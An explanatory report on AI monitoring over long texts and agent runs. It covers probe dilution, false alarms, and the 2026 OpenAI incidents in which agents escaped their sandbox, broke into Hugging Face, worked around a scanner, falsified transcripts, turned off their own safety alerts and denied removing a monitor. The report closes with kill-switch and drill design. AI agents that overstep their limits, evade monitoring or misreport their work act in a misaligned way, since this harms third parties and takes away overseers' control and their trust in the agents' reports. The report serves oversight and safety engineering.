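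An attention probe only delays this dilution. Suppose each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Among 1,000 harmless tokens, the 100 harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight, and the score is 1.97. If the number of harmless tokens grows to 900,000, the harmful tokens' share falls to 10%, the score drops to −0.7, and the alarm does not go off.

A probe that takes the highest token score avoids dilution entirely, because the harmful tokens still score 2 however much code surrounds them. But every harmless token is then another chance for a false alarm. If each one has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a harmless text of n tokens sets off the alarm is

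1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when any token exceeds a threshold, and each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. The actual figures would differ because real tokens are not independent, since code is full of repetition. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 1% for the longer text, only about one harmless token in 90 million could exceed the threshold.

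The effect is clearest in the probe that added up the highest scores from 20 heads. It missed none of the long harmful inputs, but its false alarm rate rose from 1.12% on short harmless inputs to 82.14% on long ones. Two other designs also missed none of the long harmful inputs, with false alarm rates of 6.53% and 43.97%.

Short prompts contain too little text to reveal such rare errors. The researchers had 8,283 harmless short prompts for setting thresholds. Even if these averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain only about as much text as nine of the long inputs.

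### Two repairs

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Suppose one odd token in the invented example's harmless code scores 9. A plain maximum would set off the alarm. The highest ten-token average, ignoring the attention weights, is (9 − 9)/10 = 0, which does not exceed the threshold. A harmful request longer than ten tokens fills an entire run, so it still scores 2.

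This design missed 3.03% of long harmful inputs despite being trained on short ones. The other fix was to add long inputs to the training data of an ordinary attention probe, which reduced its miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34%. That made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for long inputs don't fit in the chips' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out.

The results don't show which repair is more accurate. The paper gives two sizes for its set of long harmful inputs, 1,718 and 436, but nearly all the percentages fit a set of 231. In a set that small, the gap between 3.03% and 1.34% is about four inputs. The researchers also chose their preferred design after seeing test results, so its true miss rate may be a little higher than reported. Neither problem casts doubt on the main finding, because a fall in the miss rate from 87.88% to about 3% is far too large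 to be chance.

A third approach used software to search for a better probe. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 designs and also arrived at ones built around a maximum. The final design missed 4.76% of long harmful inputs. But the search had used some long inputs as feedback, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle input lengths that weren't used to develop it.

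Probes also work well as a first filter. In the best combination, the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty margins were wide.

These results concern one kind of misuse and artificial inputs in which a short request sits in a mass of unrelated code. The repairs helped much less when danger built up gradually. In a separate test on conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, the selected probe missed 26.25% of the conversations and the probe with long training missed 29.34%. The experiment also measured input length rather than elapsed time, and an agent can wait for hours while adding hardly any tokens.

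### Safeguards in long conversations

The monitored model itself may become less safe during long use. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

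OpenAI also reported that its monitor, a classifier that blocks harmful content, sometimes underestimated how severe the content was, so it was adjusting the classifier's thresholds. Better thresholds may block some of the bad answers a model gives late in a conversation, but they won't stop the model from weakening.

As its first change, OpenAI announced in September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through the context before it answers (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chooses a model separately for each message and that the switch is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). A long conversation can therefore return to the default model, so that model's behaviour late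 in a conversation matters as much as before.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) described an updated default model and a new test of long conversations that were especially likely to go wrong. The company estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on this test. That result depends on who does the grading, and clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses to people in distress agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

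Signs of danger can also be spread over several conversations that each look harmless alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries" for this problem. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

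In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in long single conversations improved with these and related updates by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and the second would leave most answers unsafe. OpenAI also scored the summaries at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more for these summaries than for a single answer, because ChatGPT can carry a mistake in them into later conversations.

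### Monitoring a sequence of actions

An agent that works alone for hours can do more damage than a chatbot, and it may have no user reading along. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model designed to work for very long periods behaved when staff began using it. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

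In one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up trying to get out. A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no violation.

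In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then worked around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each action in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result. A trigger that checks one action at a time doesn't evaluate the combined effect of the sequence.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI had also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and says that training the new model to address this kept it within its limits for longer.

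To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It gave no detection or false alarm rates, and the model did not always misbehave in the same way during the replay.

The judgement of severity is also open to question. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The monitor did not block the command, which did no harm because it timed out before it ran.

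OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that deployment over the next several weeks. The claim does not cover the evaluation that same month in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task, much as they do over a long text. Suppose a monitor checks every action and has a 0.1% chance of wrongly pausing the session each time. If the checks are independent, a harmless task of ten actions has a 1% chance of a false pause, but one of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A threshold that suits hour-long tasks may need adjusting for week-long ones.

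### When the monitored model loses track of a limit

Researchers have only begun to study how agents behave over time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on checking AI agents and classed only 14 as mainly about whether the checks remain valid over time. Some of the most useful recent experiments examine the monitored model and suggest two reasons it may break a rule late in a task.

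An agent may break a safety rule because the rule appears too far back in its history. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a test for this, which gives an agent the same task twice. In one version, the current task description states the safety rule. In the other, the rule still applies but appears only in the earlier history. An agent that completes the first version safely and the second unsafely can follow the rule, so the failure comes from losing track of it.

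The other reason is that the agent still has the rule but puts the task first. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on long tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Greater persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. Violations were common when the simulated user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust in the agent, and less common when the user questioned its work. All the tasks were long, so the experiment shows the effect of persistence rather than length. Still, a long task gives a persistent agent more time to break a rule, and the user is less likely to be watching.

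Repeating the rule could help with the first problem. It is less effective for the second, where having a user who asks questions seems to help more.

### When the monitor loses track

Other experiments lengthen the record the monitor has to check while keeping the danger much the same. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger used Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 to look for subtly dangerous actions by coding agents. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they appeared on their own. Reminding the models of their task at intervals throughout the record partly restored their performance.

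In the Google experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on long inputs than on short ones, but its task was easier. A request for help with a cyberattack is much easier to notice among files of unrelated code than one bad action is among thousands of similar harmless ones.

Some monitors also handle length far better than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on records of 2 to 64 turns. Average accuracy fell smoothly as the records grew, but two monitors that were nearly perfect on short records did hardly better than chance on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* found nothing in their short-record results that predicted this. Similarly, of the two smaller Gemini models, Flash Lite missed only slightly more short harmful requests than Flash, but about nine times as many long ones.

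Monitors can do worse as runs get longer, even when the runs are far shorter than a task that lasts for days. *StepShield* (2026) scored monitors on whether they detected a rogue agent in time to intervene. A language model acting as judge scored 0.71 on runs of three to eight steps and 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. A simpler monitor with fixed rules fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

Tests like these can also mislead because failing runs tend to be longer than successful ones, so a monitor could score well by counting steps without detecting danger. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) checked for this problem in agents that stop before finishing a task. Monitors that used the agent's internal states outperformed run length alone, which is encouraging for activation probes. But when failures were rare, most alarms were still likely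 to be false, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

### How much history a monitor needs

Giving the monitor more of the record doesn't always help. The judge in *StepShield* scored 0.52 when it saw only the current step, 0.59 with the five steps before it and 0.55 with the full history. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), adding three steps of context raised a judge's detection rate from 52.6% to 57.9% but also raised its false alarm rate from 38.2% to 47.1%. Both tests were limited, and *SafetyDrift*'s margins of uncertainty overlap almost completely. At most, the results suggest that old and irrelevant steps can distract a language model, much as harmless tokens dilute an average.

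OpenAI added its new monitor because short stretches of activity can look innocent. A monitor given only five steps can't connect an action with something that happened three hours earlier, but one given the whole record may miss the connection because there is so much text.

A short running note might be a good compromise. ChatGPT's safety summaries already work this way for conversations. For an agent, the note could list the limits the user has set and the attempts that safeguards have blocked. The monitor would then compare each new action with a few lines instead of a million tokens, but it would not see anything the note left out.

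When software can check a limit exactly, it is better not to rely on a language model's memory. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that has to avoid an obstacle. By the time the arm gets near it, the controlling model may have processed tens of thousands of tokens since the instruction to keep clear. The system therefore stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, and separate software checks the planned route against it before the arm moves. This check works as well after several hundred steps as after ten, as long as the obstacle is still at its recorded position.

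## OpenAI's research agents in 2026: alerts that did not stop the activity

Software that checks a robot arm's route can stop the arm by itself, but many monitors of AI agents only send an alert, and people decide whether to stop the work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI investigated two alerts about its research agents. It let the evaluation continue after the first alert, and made repairs and restarted evaluations after the second. Agents in the restarted evaluations left their intended environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

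The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters its products use to block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. But the agents all installed software from the same internal package server, and agents in earlier training runs had found that they could leave each other messages there.

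### From the first message to the last shutdown

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server, asking other agents for a missing file | None known |
| 26 May | Agents gain internet access they were not meant to have | Around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
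| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashes the package server, and a second alert follows | Staff find that agents have administrator access and take the server offline |
| 6–7 July | | Staff rebuild the server, block the known routes and resume the evaluations |
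| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | None known |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | None known |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raises an alert at 12:03 | Staff begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation |
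| 23 July | | OpenAI reports that all work with the model family has shut down |
| 29 July | Another saved version of the model turns up, still in use | OpenAI shuts it down |

The alert that finally led to a stop came 68 days after the first message. It concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, and the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Staff connected that activity to the intrusion only on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials.

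Even on 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and such a tool is a much weaker safeguard once the agents it monitors have its credentials.

The full shutdown took ten days because a model can exist in many copies and a shutdown order reaches only the ones people know about. Nobody had listed the copy that turned up on 29 July.

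### Missing coverage, unconnected signals and a decision to continue

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. These monitors did not run on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. No monitor therefore checked the agents' written reasoning, which was the best evidence of what they intended.

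People did notice some of the activity, so missing coverage can't explain everything. A team saw the messages in late May. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server as a message board. Yet the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They treated the problem as a compromised server, which was correct but incomplete.

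Each group seems to have judged its own alert from scratch, with nobody adding up the warnings as a CUSUM adds up small excesses. Part of the reason may be that the company treated the alerts as research findings to be published rather than security incidents that needed an immediate response. In a September statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question".

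Some of the earliest signs may have been outside OpenAI's network. Engadget reports that researchers traced more than 15,000 edits on a German-language coding forum to OpenAI's agents, going back to mid-May. In OpenAI's timeline, the first confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform is dated 26 May.

The advice of 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the staff had an alert, had traced its cause and still let the run continue. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. A network scan may have looked like part of the task in an evaluation that asks agents to attack software.

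Stopping that run would probably have prevented the outage. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before the alert, and they kept using it for eight more days. To prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face, staff would also have had to ask why agents that were meant to be isolated were talking to each other. That intrusion came from evaluations that started on or after 7 July, and it used a different flaw in the server.

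The decision to resume on 7 July therefore probably mattered more. The repairs addressed known causes by removing shared credentials and blocking the routes that agents had used before. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it again less than 47 hours later. An outcome-based trigger, one that fired whenever an agent reached the outside internet by any route, could have fired at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers.

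In its summary, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report says only that they "could have". Given what the responders knew on 27 June, the summary's wording seems right.

### What outside investigators checked

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check on this account. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

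The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These numbers support OpenAI's description of a large, coordinated effort. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages, so a monitor of the whole package server might have caught the activity early, much as Waymo can detect a blackout by counting requests across its fleet.

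METR reports that the attack subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once, and OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 5 and 19 July. The published evidence suggests that no alarm at OpenAI ended the intrusion.

METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The difference matters because a monitor isn't independent of an agent if the agent can edit the records the monitor relies on. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read different records from the ones METR received, or if the two investigations covered different attempts.

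METR's report does not establish who knew what before 7 July or whether the repairs work, because OpenAI's handling of the alerts and its planned changes were outside the investigation's scope. METR had also not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says that its staff relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

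### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

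The important change is that, under the new rule, a run stops after an alert unless somebody can show that the alert is wrong. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop. An explanation such as "this is only an ExploitGym run" would not be enough under the new rule, because the alert would still be true.

At the slowest pace the rule allows, an agent can work for about an hour after the monitor first finds a problem. In July, that delay would have been too long to stop some steps but short enough to stop others. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and credentials for the company's systems were on the message board 26 minutes later. The agents did not run their own commands on the company's servers until 16:07. An alert at 04:38 could therefore still have prevented the worst of the intrusion, and an alert three days earlier, when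 the agents reached the internet, could have prevented all of it.

The rule covers only severe alerts, so its effect depends on how OpenAI rates each alert. The August report describes the framework for rating severity as still in development. If staff had rated the network scan of 27 June as minor, the 30-minute limit would not have applied.

False alarms could also make the rule hard to keep. METR says the July evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents. If 30,000 harmless runs took place in a day and 0.1% of them set off a severe alert, staff would get 30 false pages, which would take 15 hours to check at half an hour each. At a 1% rate, checking would take 150 hours a day, and people would soon look for reasons to treat alerts as less severe. OpenAI has not published its false alarm rate. Its product documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a similar monitor for customers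 can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

In August, the rule still depended on staff responding when they were paged. OpenAI was building a way to end evaluations automatically if staff did not respond within a short time, and said its goal was fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. It was also developing a tool to stop all runs of a given kind at once, which might have shortened the ten-day search for copies of the model.

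### Would the present monitor have paged anyone?

OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by late August "would have caught the initial relevant activity and paged our security team" if it had been running in July. The page would have come more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, which is more than enough time for a rule that needs about an hour.

The claim is plausible for this incident. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described an action against Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. The monitor would also have had many opportunities to raise an alert. If each of the first 50 agents on the message board independently had a 5% chance of setting off a severe alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 92%. The agents' reasoning was probably too similar for full independence, so the true figure could be lower.

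But OpenAI made the claim about an incident whose details it already knew. During its investigation, it improved the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, "using the hindsight of our investigation". OpenAI doesn't specify how much of that improvement went into the deployed version. If much of it did, the replay may overstate how well the monitor would catch a new kind of failure. Guard models in the MOOD benchmark did far worse on withheld kinds of harm than on familiar ones, so knowing the failure in advance can make a large difference.

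The claim also has no false alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the activity too. Judging the claim requires knowing how many other pages the same monitor would have sent in May, June and July, when OpenAI's models were often cheating on tasks in less harmful ways. OpenAI's replay test of its monitor for sequences of actions also lacked a false alarm rate.

Paging staff would not have guaranteed that the activity stopped, either. The staff on call on 27 June had an alert and a largely correct explanation two weeks before the breach. OpenAI's claim is about detection, which did not fail in June.

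### The repairs meet a live incident

On 20 September, an unreleased OpenAI model was training on a search task that it was supposed to complete without live internet access. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. In four of them, it asked for ways to reach the wider web.

The monitor worked well. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). This incident is much better evidence for the monitor than the July replay because OpenAI didn't have the benefit of hindsight. However, the behaviour was close to what the company had just taught the monitor to detect.

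The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, which says the failure led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. Even if the 30-minute limit began only with that acknowledgement, they exceeded it by about two hours.

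| | 19 July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to human acknowledgement | Not published | 3 minutes |
| Alert to first stop | 5 hours 34 minutes | About 2 hours 33 minutes |
| Automatic stop | None known | Failed |

Staff who expect a dangerous run to stop by itself may assume that a run that keeps going isn't dangerous. The operators at Fukushima's unit 1 had a similar problem in reverse, when a loss of power produced the same signal as a broken pipe. If a control panel showed "stop ordered, run still active", staff would know that the shutdown had failed and that they had to act.

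A rule that terminates a run when nobody answers a page would not have solved this problem, because somebody answered within three minutes. Acknowledging an alert shows only that a person has seen it. A safer rule would keep the termination timer running until that person stops the run or records why the alert is false.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held, so the monitor worked as a backup. However, the automatic stop had failed, so detection would protect nobody until someone ended the model's access.

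OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. It also added blocks at two independent layers of the network and decided not to resume training the model involved. That model had acted this way even though its training already penalised the behaviour.

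The wider pause came about five days after the incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced it within hours of disclosing other incidents, which involved federal websites. It was the second halt in three months, and OpenAI expects to need more. A pause gives engineers time to fix a system, but it can't replace a shutdown that has to work in minutes, because the decision to pause takes days.

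### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, and that on 6 October one running GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor from a program it was moving. Both agents were doing ordinary coding work for OpenAI staff. Either the September pause had ended by then or it did not cover this work.

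In the first case, a researcher had told the agent not to post any messages on Slack, and the agent eventually applied that instruction to safety alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that the monitor kept recording problems but no one was alerted. In the second case, the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, and the agent denied it.

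The 30-minute rule offers no protection here, because the 30 minutes don't start until an alert reaches someone. OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. Anything below the highest rating seems too low for an agent that turns off its own alarm, even if it does no other harm at the time, because every later alert depends on the alarm being on.

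The October agents weakened their monitoring during routine work that nobody had designed to test their limits. This makes it harder to attribute what happened in July to the conditions in ExploitGym, which combined reduced safeguards with tasks that may have been impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its production set-up could make attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for the October agents' behaviour, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). The company plans further tests to learn whether the agents failed to see why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

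OpenAI also found several cases in which an agent started a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The monitor still covered the agent, but not the new deployment.

OpenAI has since instructed the model that reviews its coding agents' actions to block any attempt to disable monitoring. According to Help Net Security, it also plans to require a safety case for monitoring each category of work, and to automatically terminate any work that does not meet this requirement. The first measure depends on the reviewing model recognising an attempt to disable monitoring even when the agent describes it as routine. The second depends on automatic termination, which did not work on 20 September.

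## Stopping an AI system: technical requirements, drills and proposed laws

A working stop command may not stop all of an AI agent, because an agent consists of several parts, often on different companies' computers, and some can keep running after others have stopped. As Axios explains in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single switch shuts everything down. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that halt the agents and also shut down the resources they need.

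### One stop command for a payment agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays about two a minute. The agent starts paying forged invoices, and an accountant presses a button marked "stop".

The model behind the agent runs on an AI developer's servers and also serves thousands of other businesses. The developer can refuse requests from this one account, but it is very unlikely to switch off the model for everyone because of a few forged invoices. The accountant's button more likely shuts down the agent software, which sends each invoice to the model and makes a payment based on the answer.

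That program may start again within seconds. Companies often use a second program to restart any software that crashes, and it will treat the accountant's stop as a crash unless somebody turns off the second program first. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on this problem, points out that software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and even plan for somebody pulling out the power supply. These precautions keep software running, so they also make a misbehaving agent harder to stop.

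Cancelling the agent's credentials is a separate step from ending its program. The bank accepts orders from any program that presents the company's digital key, so if a second program also has the key, the bank has to cancel the key to stop the orders. Blocking the company's network connections would stop orders from both programs, but not from a copy of the agent on a rented server elsewhere.

If all this takes 20 minutes, the agent makes another 40 payments, and none of these steps brings the money back. The bank can try to recall it, though a fraudster may already have emptied the account. Someone also has to separate the forged invoices from the real ones, because recalling all 40 payments would take money from honest suppliers.

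| Part | How to stop or reverse it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer refuses the account's requests | Payments already in a queue |
| Agent software | Staff end the program and turn off automatic restarts | Copies of the program |
| Credentials | The bank cancels the key | Anything that uses a different key |
| Network access | A firewall blocks outgoing connections | Programs on other networks |
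| Copies elsewhere | Staff find and end each one | Any copy that nobody has listed |
| Payments already sent | The bank recalls them | Losses from money that has already moved on |

Cancelling the key first stops the losses soonest, but it may interrupt a payment partway through. If the bank has sent the money but the agent has not yet recorded it, the invoice still looks unpaid, and the agent may pay it again after a restart. A unique number on each payment lets the bank reject the duplicate.

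The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly warns that ending an agent's process may not be enough to stop it, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Organisations may also need to cut the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its connection to the model.

### A stop command or a permission that expires

A shutdown button works only if its command reaches the AI system. The alternative is to give the system permission to run that expires unless a person or another program renews it, much as a lift's brakes close when the power is cut.

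Suppose the agent's bank key expires after ten minutes unless the company renews it, which the company does every two minutes. If the company loses contact with both the agent and the bank, it can't send a stop command, but the agent can keep paying invoices for at most ten more minutes, or about 20 payments. If the key didn't expire, the agent may keep paying until somebody repairs the connection. An interruption of less than eight minutes never stops the agent, because the key has at least eight minutes left whenever contact fails.

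A shorter-lived permission limits the damage further but makes the agent stop during shorter interruptions. When communication works, a stop command is faster than waiting for a key to expire, so it makes sense to have both stop commands and expiring keys. Turner reports that the NCSC recommends giving credentials the shortest workable lifetime.

A program should renew the key only if the monitor is running, its alerts are reaching somebody and no serious alert is open. If the program renews the key every two minutes regardless, the agent can pay forged invoices all night as long as the connection works. Under the stricter rule, an agent that turned off its own alerts, as one did at OpenAI in October, would soon lose its permission to work.

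The bank should check the expiry time rather than rely on the agent to do it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, as Gruetzemacher notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). A program that enforces its own expiry can also fail because of an ordinary fault, such as a wrong clock.

Expiry is more dangerous when people depend on the agent. If an agent orders a hospital's medicines, a network failure that lasts 11 minutes could stop the orders during an emergency, much as Fukushima's pipe-break trigger closed the cooling valves when the power failed. With a stop command, the same failure would let the orders continue, but nobody could correct them. If hundreds of agents depend on one renewal service, its failure stops them all at once.

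A hospital could let an AI purchasing agent's permissions expire at different times. The agent might lose permission to use new suppliers after ten minutes but still be able to reorder standard medicines, in normal amounts, for two days. This fail-operational design needs people or simpler software to take over before the two days run out. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies suggests considering lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks. Ordinary software may be enough for standard medicine orders.

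### How often a switch fails when somebody needs it

A stop switch can be broken for months without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it. Engineers measure this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety device doesn't work when needed.

Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate λ of 0.00001 an hour, or about one in 11 years. The chance that the switch has failed t hours after its last test is about λt, as long as that number is small. An emergency can come at any time between two tests, so with T hours between tests the average is

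probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2.

A year has 8,760 hours, so annual testing gives 0.0876/2, or about 4.4%. Monthly testing gives about 0.37%. The switch breaks just as often in both cases, but with monthly tests somebody finds and repairs the fault sooner.

A second switch helps less than one might expect. Suppose the company tests both switches once a year, and 10% of each switch's failures have a shared cause that disables the other too. Both might rely on the same login service, for example. The separate failures occur at a rate of 0.9λ, so the chance that both switches have failed separately by time t is (0.9λt)². The average of t² over the year is T²/3, which gives

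(0.9λT)²/3 + 0.1λT/2 ≈ 0.21% + 0.44% = 0.65%.

About two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Squaring 4.4%, as if the switches failed independently, gives only 0.19%. In this example, one switch tested monthly protects better than two tested yearly.

These calculations assume that each test finds every fault. Suppose the monthly test of a single switch misses 10% of faults because staff check that the agent software ends but not that the bank cancels the key. The missed faults build up until somebody does a complete test. If nobody does one for five years, the average probability of failure over that period is about 2.5%, nearly seven times the 0.37% calculated for monthly tests that find every fault.

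The formula covers random faults whose rate engineers have estimated from experience, but it doesn't cover unforeseen disturbances. A shutdown switch that reaches only listed copies of a system will fail whenever an unlisted copy exists, even if the switch has just passed a test. An agent finding a new route around a firewall isn't a random fault either, and engineers can't use past equipment failures to estimate how often it will happen.

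Even the random failure rate is hard to establish for a new kind of switch. If a switch works in all of 60 independent drills, its true failure rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successful drills in a row under similar conditions.

### Shutdown drills

In a useful drill, staff order a real stop and measure the time until the agent's last action. For the payment agent, they should measure this at the bank, because the control panel may show "stopped" when one program has ended but another is still sending payments.

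The NCSC suggests that organisations first run experiments with agents during office hours, when more people can watch them, and allow night and weekend work later. Shutdown drills should then cover nights and weekends too, because a drill held during office hours doesn't test the response at other times. These drills should involve the staff who would be on duty, with no warning to the person who has to press the button.

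The organisers should also build problems into the drill. They can disconnect the usual control panel, make the person with the bank password unavailable, or start the drill while a payment is half finished. They can also hide a harmless extra copy of the agent on another server and see whether anyone finds it. OpenAI's ten-day search for copies of its research model suggests that this would be one of the most useful tests.

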